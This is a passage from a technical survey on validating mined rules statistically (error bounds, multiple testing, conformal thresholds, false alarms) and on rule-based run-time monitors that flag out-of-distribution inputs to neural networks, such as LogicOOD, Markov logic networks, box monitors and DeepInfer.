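The quantity np − X is a sum of n independent terms, one per item, and each term has an average of zero and a range of length 1. Hoeffding proved that such a term contributes a factor of at most e^(t²/8) to the average. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−tnε + nt²/8), which is smallest at t = 4ε:

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable risk of error, gives the margin

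ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 50,000 items and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.55 percentage points. If 100 of the items violate the rule, the observed rate is 0.2%, and the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.75%. A margin that covers errors in both directions is slightly wider, at 0.61 points. This two-sided margin is based on the form of the inequality in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015).

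Hoeffding's bound holds for any violation rate, so it is looser than necessary for rules that genuine items rarely break. For 100 violations in 50,000 items, it gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the violation rate, while an exact calculation gives 0.24%. The improvement is largest when the test data contain no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n items is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. For 50,000 items, the upper limit is therefore about 0.006%.

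### Choosing among many rules

Suppose a miner returns 1,000 rules, each broken by 0.5% of genuine items, and a user tests them all on 1,000 items. Each rule has a 0.7% chance of showing no violations, so about seven will show none. A user who picks one of these and applies the 3/n limit will wrongly conclude that its true violation rate is below 0.3%.

The remedy is to divide the acceptable risk among the rules. The chance that at least one of 1,000 statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each statement may have a risk of only 0.05/1,000. For 50,000 test items, this has the following effect:

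| | One rule, fixed in advance | Best of 1,000 rules, all fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding margin | 0.55 points | 1.0 point |
| Upper limit with no violations | 0.006% | 0.02% |

The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. A million rules would raise it only to 1.3 points. The user only has to count the rules that are checked on the test data, not every candidate considered during mining.

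Many miners also run significance tests, for example to check whether two columns are related. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) points out that if a program tests 100,000 spurious patterns at the 5% level, about 5,000 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which limits the chance of accepting even one spurious pattern. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of spurious patterns among those accepted, so it finds more of the true ones. The tutorial favours the stricter kind of control where a false discovery is intolerable and the looser kind for exploration. By that reasoning, a rule intended for a proof should be tested under the stricter kind.

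### Rules adjusted to their test data

These corrections assume the list of rules is final before anyone looks at the test data. If an engineer studies the violations, changes the rule and tests it again on the same items, the new rule depends on chance features of that sample. The engineer also cannot say how many other rules a different sample would have suggested, so it is unclear how many rules to correct for.

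Dwork and colleagues show how much held-out data can overstate a classifier's accuracy when the same data helped choose its attributes. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out items was over 63%. For a classifier fixed in advance, the 95% margin of error would have been 1.2 points.

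The safest solution is to draw a new sample for each round of changes. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less data, in which a program controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the results on the training and held-out data are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In the same experiment, the program kept the analyst from fitting the classifier to the held-out data.

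### Transitions that are still unseen

For rules that list the allowed transitions, as in the chorale study, the main risk is that the list is incomplete. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which is also attributed to Alan Turing, predicts how often this will matter without using any held-out data:

share of new transitions that will be unseen ≈ (number of transitions seen exactly once) / n.

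If 300 of 10,000 observed transitions occurred only once, about 3% of new ones will be missing from the list and count as violations.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain why this works in *Just Wing It*. If we take one observation out of the sample and treat it as new, it is missing from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. Repeating this for all 10,000 observations gives 300 misses, or 3%.

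How much future data is likely to be new depends on whether a rule lists activities or the transitions between them. In *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025) use a short log of a work process with the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Two of the nine activities, D and E, occur only once, so about 22% of future activities should be new. But six of the eight transitions occur only once, so the estimate for transitions is 75%. Imenkamp and colleagues also warn that if a small sample happens to contain nothing that occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero and the log wrongly appears complete.

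The estimate could have given Valle and colleagues a rough forecast of the 429 violations in held-out Bach, but it assumes that observations are independent, and music does not fit that assumption well. If a hymn repeats its opening phrase, each rare transition in that phrase occurs at least twice and no longer counts as seen once. Pananjady and colleagues describe an extreme case, a process that usually stays in its current state. For such a process, the estimate can average 25% or less when the true unseen share averages 75% or more. Their correction leaves out each observation together with a window of its neighbours. For chorales, a simple equivalent would be to leave out one whole piece at a time.

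For mined state machines, Cohen and Maoz estimate whether a log is complete, meaning that no further trace would change the mined model (project page *XLOG*).

### How false alarms add up

A rule that only 0.5% of genuine items break seems harmless. With 50 such rules, if violations of different rules are independent, the share of genuine items that break at least one is

1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%.

Requiring more than one violation before raising an alarm helps considerably:

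| Violations needed for an alarm | Genuine items flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the rules fail independently. If the same items broke all 50 rules, every row of the table would show 0.5%. Rules mined from the same columns often fail together. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes a system for checking data at Instagram that reduced false alarms by grouping correlated features and raising an alarm only when a whole group looks abnormal. But detectors with different designs can be nearly independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports on two detectors of AI-written text that scored 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when every alarm was presumably false. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

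Mined temporal rules can have the same problem. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) found that every rule in a specification could meet the user's confidence threshold while the specification as a whole fell below it. The simplest solution is to treat the set of rules as one detector and measure its false alarm rate on held-out data. The margin for a single rule then applies to the detector, no matter how its rules overlap.

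### When synthetic items are rare

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of incoming items are synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of them and flags 1% of genuine items. Out of 10,000 items, it flags 90 of the 100 synthetic ones and 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so 90 of its 189 alarms, or 48%, are correct.

This share, the detector's precision, depends on how common synthetic items are. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and flags 5% of human ones. Its precision is 16% if 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% if half are. Combining detectors can lower precision. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of image detectors had a precision of 13% at a prevalence of 1%, compared with 57% for one detector alone, because its false alarm rate was 9.4 times as high. The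 50 independent rules would have even lower precision if one violation were enough for an alarm. Even if they caught every synthetic item, only about 4% of their alarms would be correct.

Systems that check large volumes of data therefore aim for very low false alarm rates. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023), which learns checks for data that arrive on a regular schedule, targets rates such as 0.01%. Confirming that rate by counting alone would take about 30,000 checks without a false alarm, or 82 years of daily checks. In practice, estimating such a low rate has to rely partly on assumptions about how the data vary.

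### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction provides a way to set one threshold for a whole set of rules with a promised false alarm rate. Each item first gets a score, such as the number of rules that it breaks. If the n calibration items have scores s₁, …, s_n and a new item has score s, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The detector flags an item if p is at most α, the promised false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration items and α = 1%, it flags an item if no more than nine calibration scores are as high as its own. If the item is genuine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds regardless of how the scores are distributed or how the rules overlap. Since p is always at least 1/(n + 1), a promised rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 calibration items.

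The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration items and the new genuine item is equally likely. This condition holds for independent draws from one unchanging population, but not for data that drift over time. The calibration items must also be separate from the data used to mine or select the rules. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a set of rules that every item satisfies would meet it without detecting anything.

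A further limitation is that the promised rate is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). With continuous scores and a promised rate of 1%, about one in 20 calibration sets of 999 items leads to a true rate above 1.6%. With 9,999 items, about one in 20 leads to a true rate above 1.2%. Bates and colleagues give adjusted p-values for users who need a guarantee for their particular calibration set.

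They also show how to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items without knowing how common synthetic items are. For a batch of m items, the Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k items. In a batch of 1,000 with α = 10%, it can flag exactly ten items only if all ten have p-values of at most 0.001. The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration scores, but Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives bounds on the share of false alarms that hold for all thresholds at once, so a user can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

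### Coincidences that look like laws

A rule can pass all these tests and still be meaningless. *Auto-Relate* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a spreadsheet of nursing homes in New York State. One genuine rule is that days times daily rate equals revenue. The spreadsheet also has columns that contain 1 if a home offers a service and 0 if not, and the rule "respite care times nursing care equals palliative care" fits them because almost all the entries are zero. Held-out rows would probably satisfy it too, for the same reason.

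Their program, Auto-Relate, tests for such rules by picking two rows at random, swapping their values in some of the rule's columns and checking whether both rows still satisfy the rule. Swapping the daily rates of two homes usually breaks the revenue rule, while swapping one zero for another changes nothing. The program rejects any rule that still holds in more than half of these trials.

When the data contains errors, a second test is to check which rows violate a rule. If total revenue has three parts and a mined rule adds up only two of them, the violations occur in the rows where the third part is not zero, which shows that the rule omits a column.

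Han and colleagues tested Auto-Relate on 966 genuine and 8,102 spurious arithmetic rules. They had removed every row that violated a spurious rule, so counting violations could not separate the two groups. Auto-Relate accepted 85% of the genuine rules, and 89% of the rules it accepted were genuine.

Scrambling cannot expose a mistake in how the data were prepared. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2026) mined timing rules from 757,932 internet packets recorded by 21 receivers on four continents. Every receiver started its clock at zero, so merging the recordings onto one time axis could make an event on one continent appear to follow within seconds of an event on another. These false matches added 79.9 percentage points to the share of events that one rule seemed to explain. Separating the recordings in time removed the effect. A random split would not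 have revealed the problem, because held-out data merged in the same way would have contained the same false matches.

### When the population changes

All the bounds above assume that new items come from the same population as the held-out ones. Suppose 50,000 daytime flights all satisfy the flight-duration rule, so the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.006%. This limit is valid for daytime flights, but if overnight flights, which break the rule, later make up 5% of the schedule, the true rate rises to about 5%, more than 800 times the limit.

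A larger sample of daytime flights would only make the limit more misleading. A better check is to split the data by time or source, for example by mining rules from flights between January and June and testing them on flights from July to December. This shows how well the rules hold under changes already in the data, but not under future ones.

### What human reviewers catch

People can sometimes recognise a coincidence that statistics miss. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) sampled 100 rules that had held whenever a program's tests checked them. Half came from Daikon, a widely used miner that fills in templates, and half from a tool that asks a language model for candidates. Without knowing which tool had produced each rule, two of the researchers read the source code and judged whether the rule followed from the program's logic and its programmers'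 intent. They agreed on 89 rules, and a third researcher decided the other 11. They judged that 76% of Daikon's rules and 18% of the language model's had held only by coincidence in the tests.

The reviewers in *ClassInvGen* (2025) found a typical example of a mined rule that held only by accident. The rule, for a list-like data structure, relied on smaller elements being added first, but users can add larger ones first.

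Other reviewers have done much worse than Arvan and colleagues, who are experts and had the code in front of them. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, and tended to approve the rules whether or not they were valid. *Are My Invariants Valid?* (2019) cites an earlier study by Staats and colleagues, in which users misjudged 9% to 32% of correct mined rules and 26% to 59% of incorrect ones.

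Both studies suggest that reviewers are better at recognising good rules than at rejecting bad ones. A team that relies on human approval can measure this by mixing in some rules it knows are false and counting how many the reviewers accept.

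## Flagging inputs unlike the training data

A network trained to name traffic signs will name a sign for any picture, even one of a sofa. A run-time monitor, a program that checks a specification while the system is operating, can catch such inputs by testing them against mined rules. Conformance constraints flagged overnight flights this way, using rules that applied directly to the columns of a table. Images are harder because nobody can write "red octagon" as a rule about pixels. Researchers have either trained extra networks to recognise the concepts in a rule or mined rules about the values inside the original network.

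### Unusual, rule-breaking and misclassified inputs

Papers on this subject often mix three questions: whether an input is unusual, whether it breaks a rule, and whether the model will get it wrong. The answers can differ:

| Input | Unusual? | Breaks a rule? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight flight, given to a model that learned from daytime flights | yes | yes | yes |
| Flight with a mistyped duration, given to a model that ignores duration | yes | yes | no |
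| Picture without a sign that looks like a blue disc, named "keep left" | yes | no | yes |
| Partly covered yellow, square sign from the usual source, named "keep right" | no | yes | yes |

Both pictures come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024). The covered sign breaks a rule only because the network misnamed it, since "keep right" signs are blue and round. A warning would be useful to a driver, but a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection counts it as a false alarm because the photograph came from the same source as the training data.

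An engineer can build a separate monitor for each purpose. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for a network that finds runways in images for aircraft landing. One monitor checks whether the specified operating conditions hold. Another computes four properties of each image and checks whether they lie within ranges learned from data. A third checks whether the network's internal values resemble values seen before.

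### Scores from confidence and features

The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a number f_y for each class y and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class y = exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_i).

The detector flags an input if the network's highest class probability for it is low. But softmax only compares the known classes with one another and has no option for "none of these". If a picture of a sofa scores 8 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "priority road", the network labels it "stop" with 99.7% confidence. Kirchheim and colleagues show an unrelated picture that their network labeled "priority road" with 100% confidence.

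Other detectors use features, the values that the network computes shortly before its answer. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class centre, adjusting for how spread out the features are. Nearest-neighbour detectors store the training features and measure the distance to the nearest ones. Both can work well, but they return only a number. A rule can add a reason, such as "the picture shows a red square, but priority road signs are yellow", and an engineer can change a rule without retraining the network.

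### Strict checking of recognised concepts

The detector of Kirchheim and colleagues, LogicOOD, trains one network to name the sign, another to name its colour and a third to name its shape. The three answers together form a state, such as (stop, red, octagon). The rules have the form

class = stop ⇒ colour = red and shape = octagon.

The researchers took these rules from traffic regulations instead of mining them, and took the colour and shape labels for training from the same regulations. Only 43 of the 1,720 possible states satisfy the rules, one for each type of sign.

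LogicOOD gives every picture with an invalid state the highest outlier score. It scores the rest by combining the concept networks' confidence scores. The rationale is that if the rules hold for all genuine inputs, anything that breaks them must be an outlier, so rejecting it can only help. This reasoning applies to a picture's true state, but the detector checks only the recognised state, which may be wrong.

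The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine input. Guessing gives 50%. Kirchheim and colleagues tested three datasets of genuine images, with pictures from other datasets as outliers:

| AUROC (%) | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 86.08 | 73.90 | 74.55 |
| Confidence of the concept networks only | 99.77 | 95.89 | 98.19 |
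| Both (LogicOOD) | 99.85 | 92.19 | 98.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.70 | 98.18 | 99.86 |
| ViM, another feature-based detector | 96.96 | 99.59 | 99.94 |

The first row is for the rules alone. Their score takes only two values, so an AUROC of 86.08% means that the share of outliers they flag is 72 percentage points higher than the share of genuine signs they flag. If false alarms are rare, the rules miss about a quarter of the outliers. LogicOOD had the best result on traffic signs, by a small margin. Feature-based detectors did best on the other two datasets, and on primates, adding the rules to confidence gave a worse result than confidence alone.

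### Errors by the concept networks

The primate rules came from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, every gibbon is a lesser ape, every lesser ape is an ape, and no ape is a monkey. One network names the species, and seven others answer yes or no for groups such as apes. If each of the eight networks were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong on 15% of genuine images, and almost any single error produces an invalid state.

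Kirchheim and colleagues examined the genuine primate images that the rules rejected. The species network had misnamed 46.8% of them, compared with 18.6% of all genuine images. It had named the other 53.2% correctly, so one of the group networks must have been wrong. The rules were therefore picking out inputs that the model got wrong, but the benchmark penalised these rejections.

Adding concepts makes such rejections more likely, and adding rules cannot turn a rejected input into an accepted one, so the researchers expect a growing system to become unusable before it becomes unsafe. This is somewhat reassuring for a system that can stop and ask for help, but less so for a car on a motorway.

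Concept networks can also be consistently wrong without breaking any rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that constraints may allow several mappings between a network's outputs and the intended concepts. Suppose the rules require stop signs to be red octagons and roundabout signs to be blue circles. A system that swapped the two signs, the two colours and the two shapes would satisfy both rules on every picture. LogicOOD makes this unlikely by using separate labels for each concept. The danger is greater when the constraints are the training signal.

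### Weighted rules in a Markov logic network

Strict rejection treats every rule as a law, but many mined rules have exceptions. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, give each rule a weight learned from data. A Markov logic network is a set of logical formulas with weights that together assign a probability to every possible state z:

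P(z) = (1/Z) exp(Σ w_i φ_i(z)).

Here φ_i(z) is 1 if z satisfies rule i and 0 otherwise, w_i is the weight of that rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training sets the weights to maximize the probability of the states of the genuine training images.

With a single rule, the best weight has a simple form. Let s be the share of possible states that satisfy the rule and q the share of training images that do. The formula gives the satisfying states a total probability of s·e^w / (s·e^w + 1 − s), and training sets this equal to q, so

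w = ln[q / (1 − q)] − ln[s / (1 − s)].

For the rule "grey hair ⇒ not young", s is 0.75 because three of the four combinations of these two attributes satisfy it. If 99% of the training faces satisfy the rule, its weight is 3.5. If 75% do, the weight is 0, because the rule holds no more often than it would if all four combinations were equally common. If 60% do, the weight is −0.7, and breaking the rule makes a face look more typical.

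Computing Z would require a sum over all states, but Z is the same for every input and does not affect the ranking. The detector therefore uses the score

D(x) = −Σ w_i φ_i(x).

Breaking a rule raises the score by that rule's weight. In the traffic sign experiment, the rule that stop signs are octagons had a weight of about 4.89. A state that breaks it is about 133 times less probable than one that satisfies it, other things being equal.

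Kirchheim and Ortmeier then combine this score with an existing detector, such as Mahalanobis. They estimate p(x), the share of genuine inputs that the existing detector would score at least as high as x, and multiply:

combined score = D(x) × p(x).

Suppose there are two rules, with weights 4.9 and 2. An ordinary picture that satisfies both and has p = 0.5 scores −3.45. If it breaks the heavier rule, it scores −1. A picture that satisfies both rules but has very unusual features, with p = 0.01, scores −0.07, which makes it the most suspicious of the three. The product ranks pictures sensibly only when D is negative. If rules with negative weights made D positive, a smaller p would lower the score, and stranger features would make a picture look safer.

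### Learning the rules for faces

For traffic signs, Kirchheim and Ortmeier again used known rules. For CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "young" and "wearing lipstick", they wrote a program to find the rules:

1. Choose the attributes and list all candidate formulas up to a given size. Fourteen attributes, joined by "implies" and "not", gave 702 candidates.
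2. Start with an empty set of rules.
3. Add the next candidate, learn the weights on genuine training images, and measure the AUROC on validation images that include outliers.
4. Keep the candidate only if it raises the AUROC by at least one percentage point, and repeat step 3 until no candidates are left.

Trying every possible set of rules would take 2^702 evaluations, whereas this search takes 702. It may miss the best set, and its result can depend on the order of the candidates. Without the one-point minimum it kept 40 rules and overfitted. With it, the search returned five:

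- The person is young.
- Heavy makeup implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies grey hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- Not male implies no beard.

Nobody would endorse the first three as requirements. The two about grey hair probably received negative weights, since celebrities wearing makeup and without grey hair are common in such a collection. The rule about youth makes more sense given the outliers, which were textures during the search and mostly rooms, landscapes, plants, animals and noise in the final test. Networks trained on faces may tend to output "not young" when an image contains no face.

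The program therefore needs examples of outliers as well as genuine data, and the choice of outliers affects the rules it mines. When the researchers repeated the search with each outlier dataset, the rules usually improved on the Mahalanobis detector, but rules found with random noise did not. The researchers also warn that such rules can discriminate. For example, a bearded woman breaks the last rule, and an older person breaks the first.

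### Weighted rules compared with other detectors

The next table adds the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. "Ensemble" is the combined confidence of the concept networks. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten training runs.

| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: false alarms | Faces: AUROC | Faces: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.23 | 1.85 | 95.12 | 17.77 |
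| ViM | 99.47 | 1.71 | 84.94 | 48.59 |
| Ensemble | 99.80 | 0.86 | 83.43 | 43.09 |
| Strict rules with ensemble | 99.85 | 0.48 | 54.46 | 76.55 |
| Weighted rules alone | 86.16 | 93.76 | 84.13 | 41.63 |
| Weighted rules with ensemble | 99.89 | 0.54 | 90.42 | 24.84 |
| Weighted rules with Mahalanobis | 99.71 | 1.20 | 96.01 | 14.17 |

On traffic signs, where regulations make the rules true, weighting the rules was not clearly better than checking them strictly. On faces, strict checking was close to guessing, while the weighted rules alone did about as well as the ensemble. Rules like "the person is young" are poorly suited to strict checking.

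The gain over the best detector without rules is small in both cases. For faces, adding rules to Mahalanobis raised the AUROC by 0.89 points, less than the standard error of either figure. With a stronger network, there are also fewer false alarms for the rules to remove. With a ResNet-18, an older image network, the rules cut the ensemble's false alarms on signs from 10.1% to 8.3%. With a vision transformer, a newer design, the rate fell from 0.28% to 0.17%.

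Training with example outliers helped more on faces. Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained another network to recognise whether an input is in distribution and added a rule that every input should be in distribution. This reduced the false alarm rate of the rules used with Mahalanobis from 14.17% to 7.82%.

The rules work only if the concept networks make different mistakes. Letting the sign, colour and shape networks share all their layers except the last saves computation, but it reduced the AUROC of the weighted rules from 86% to 54%, and strict checking fell to 48%. This is probably because the detector relies on contradictions between the networks' outputs. If shared layers make a carpet look like a stop sign, they also make it look red and octagonal, so no rule is broken. With shared layers, adding weighted rules to the ensemble lowered its AUROC from 99.14% to 98.88%.

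### Training without examples of violations

A network could also learn to judge from an image whether a whole rule is satisfied, instead of combining separate answers that may be wrong. But if no training image breaks the rule, the network can be right on all of them by always answering "satisfied". *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing violations by combining features from different images. The user provides the rules, which may be mined or written by hand.

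Chimera training teaches a network to detect violations of a rule such as "if there is a baby, an adult is watching" without real or generated images of an unwatched baby. The network receives a pair (z_i, z_j), where z_i holds the features of an image with a baby and an adult, and z_j holds those of an empty street. It takes "baby" from the first half and "adult watching" from the second. The first image has a baby and the second has no adult watching, so the correct label, "violated", follows from the logic of "implies". When the system is operating, both halves come from the same image.

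The main alternative computes the probability of a rule from the probabilities of its parts, assuming that they are independent. For "A implies B", this gives

P(A ⇒ B) = 1 − p_A × (1 − p_B).

If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.2, the rule holds with a probability of 0.28. Ascárate and colleagues compared the methods on videos of colliding objects (CLEVRER), photographs (OpenImages) and videos of real scenes (VidOR). The figures are average AUROCs for telling images that break a rule from those that satisfy it:

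| Data | Rules | Independence formula | Trained on ordinary images | Chimera training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 26 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages | 16 | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| VidOR | 35 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

Training on ordinary images failed completely, as expected. The independence formula was nearly perfect on still images of simple shapes, with an AUROC of 0.9995. It did worse when the events in a rule depend on each other, as collisions and their timing do. On VidOR, the concept networks were very weak, with an average precision of 0.057, but chimera training still produced a useful signal.

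The full method trains a separate small network for each "and", "or" and "implies" in a rule. A single network for the whole rule did almost as well with chimera training (0.829, 0.893 and 0.708), so most of the benefit comes from the artificial violations.

These results show only how well the method detects images that break a given rule. For example, it detects violations of the OpenImages rule "tableware implies bottle" with an AUROC of 0.954, but a plate without a bottle is not unusual, and a classifier won't necessarily fail on it. Ascárate and colleagues acknowledge that mined rules can encode spurious correlations and raise the scores of legitimate but rare cases. They did not compare their method with detectors that use no rules.

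### Boxes around neuron values

Concept networks need labels for every concept. A box monitor works without them by treating the network's neurons as the columns of a table and the training inputs as its rows. It mines the range of values in each column, and the ranges for one layer form a box.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced this monitor. The monitor records the values of a layer near the output for every training input that the network classifies correctly, and stores separate boxes for each class. In operation, it accepts an input only if the values lie inside a box for the class that the network predicts.

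Their example has a layer of two neurons. Four training inputs of class A produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A is therefore 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Five inputs of class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. Four new inputs might then fare as follows:

| Neuron values | Predicted class | Verdict |
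|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.47) | A | accept |
| (0.45, 0.60) | A | flag: the second value is above 0.51 |
| (0.02, 0.30) | A | flag: both values are outside the box for A |
| (0.02, 0.30) | B | accept |

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). One box around all five accepts (0.9, 0.9), which is far from every point. Grouping the first three points and the last two gives two boxes whose combined area is an eighth as large, and both exclude (0.9, 0.9). Henzinger and colleagues therefore run a clustering algorithm on each class before building the boxes.

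Their monitor never flags an input it saw in training. They also prove that if no further input of a known class could enlarge the boxes, every flagged input does not belong to the predicted class. However, an engineer cannot confirm that this condition holds. There is also no matching guarantee for accepted inputs, because an outlier may produce values inside a box.

Layers with many neurons need a lot of data. A range mined from 999 inputs has a 0.2% chance of excluding the next genuine input, so 84 such ranges could exclude up to 17% of genuine inputs. Henzinger and colleagues had this problem with traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class and 84 neurons in the last hidden layer, so they enlarged the boxes by 10%. For a network trained on five of the ten handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms but also some detections.

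Boxes did better than a confidence threshold when the network knew only a few classes. With three known types of clothing, the network assigned almost all its confidence to one or two classes even for a type it had never seen. The monitor took about two seconds for 10,000 digits. A tighter shape, with extra limits on each pair of neurons, took 121 seconds and did worse than simple boxes on four layers.

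### Later box monitors

The original monitor gives only a yes or no. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many values lie outside their ranges and takes the lowest count over all boxes for the predicted class. With the single box for A above, (0.45, 0.60) scores 1 and (0.02, 0.30) scores 2. An engineer can then use held-out data to set the score threshold.

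Their method also covers several layers at once. In an image network, a channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. Because the pattern can appear anywhere in the picture, the method summarises each channel by its smallest value, largest value and share of active positions instead of storing every position separately. The boxes take much less memory than a nearest-neighbour detector, which stores a set of training features, and they don't require each class to have a bell-shaped distribution, as the Mahalanobis detector does. Yahiaoui and colleagues report strong results on standard image benchmarks.

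*RangeAD* (2026) instead sets the ranges using quantiles, such as the value that only 1% of the normal activations fall below, so a few odd training inputs cannot widen a range.

Two other methods try to predict whether the model will be wrong. Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the inputs that the network misclassified in training. Their method accepts an input that falls only in the boxes for correct decisions, marks one that falls in both kinds as "uncertain", and rejects any other. *Prophecy* (2025) mines rules about neuron activations for correct and for incorrect predictions. For a new input, it counts how many rules of each kind hold across the layers and follows the majority, or returns "uncertain" if there is a tie.

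### DeepInfer's input conditions

A monitor could also derive limits on the inputs from the network's weights. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) built a tool called DeepInfer to do this, described in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*. They object that conformance constraints depend only on the data, so two different models trained on the same table get the same constraints.

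DeepInfer uses an idea from program verification called the weakest precondition, the broadest condition on a program's inputs that guarantees a required result. It starts from a requirement on the network's output, such as "at least 0.95", and works backwards through the layers to a limit for each input column. It then counts how often new data break these limits, compares that count with an average from validation data, and labels each prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

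To go backwards through a layer y = Wx + b, the tool uses a least-squares inverse of the weights, γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, and turns the requirement y ≥ n into

x ≥ γn − b.

The formula does not give a true precondition. For a layer with one input, y = 2x + 1, and the requirement y ≥ 5, it gives x ≥ 1.5, but x = 1.5 produces only y = 4. Solving 2x + 1 = 5 gives the correct bound, γ(n − b), which is 2.

Correcting the formula is not enough when a layer has several inputs. Suppose y = x₁ − x₂ and the requirement is y ≥ 2. WᵀW has no inverse here, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the limits are x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1. The input (1, 5) meets both limits but gives y = −4, while (0, −3) breaks both and gives y = 3. The limits are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary. The true weakest precondition is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, which separate limits on x₁ and x₂ cannot express.

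DeepInfer is therefore a heuristic and has to be judged by its results. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 models for four tables of data, covering diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate models, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84. SelfChecker, an alternative that compares a network's internal features with those from training, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 score of 0.52. But SelfChecker was unsuited to many of these models, crashing on some and accepting no predictions on many others.

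Recall here is the share of correct predictions that DeepInfer accepts, so accepting everything gives a recall of 1. For one diabetes model, DeepInfer accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions and 33 of 34 wrong ones. Its F1 score was 0.874, and accepting every prediction would have scored 0.875. For 24 of the 29 models, DeepInfer accepted at least 83% of the wrong predictions, and four of the remaining five models made only two wrong predictions each. The first bank model was right on only about half of the new rows, and DeepInfer accepted 94% of its wrong predictions and 92% of its correct ones.

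Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions. They seem to have compared totals for whole models, and larger tables have more violations and more wrong predictions. Among the nine credit models, violations ranged from 959 to 2,401 while the number of wrong predictions stayed at two.

### What a detector can learn from genuine data

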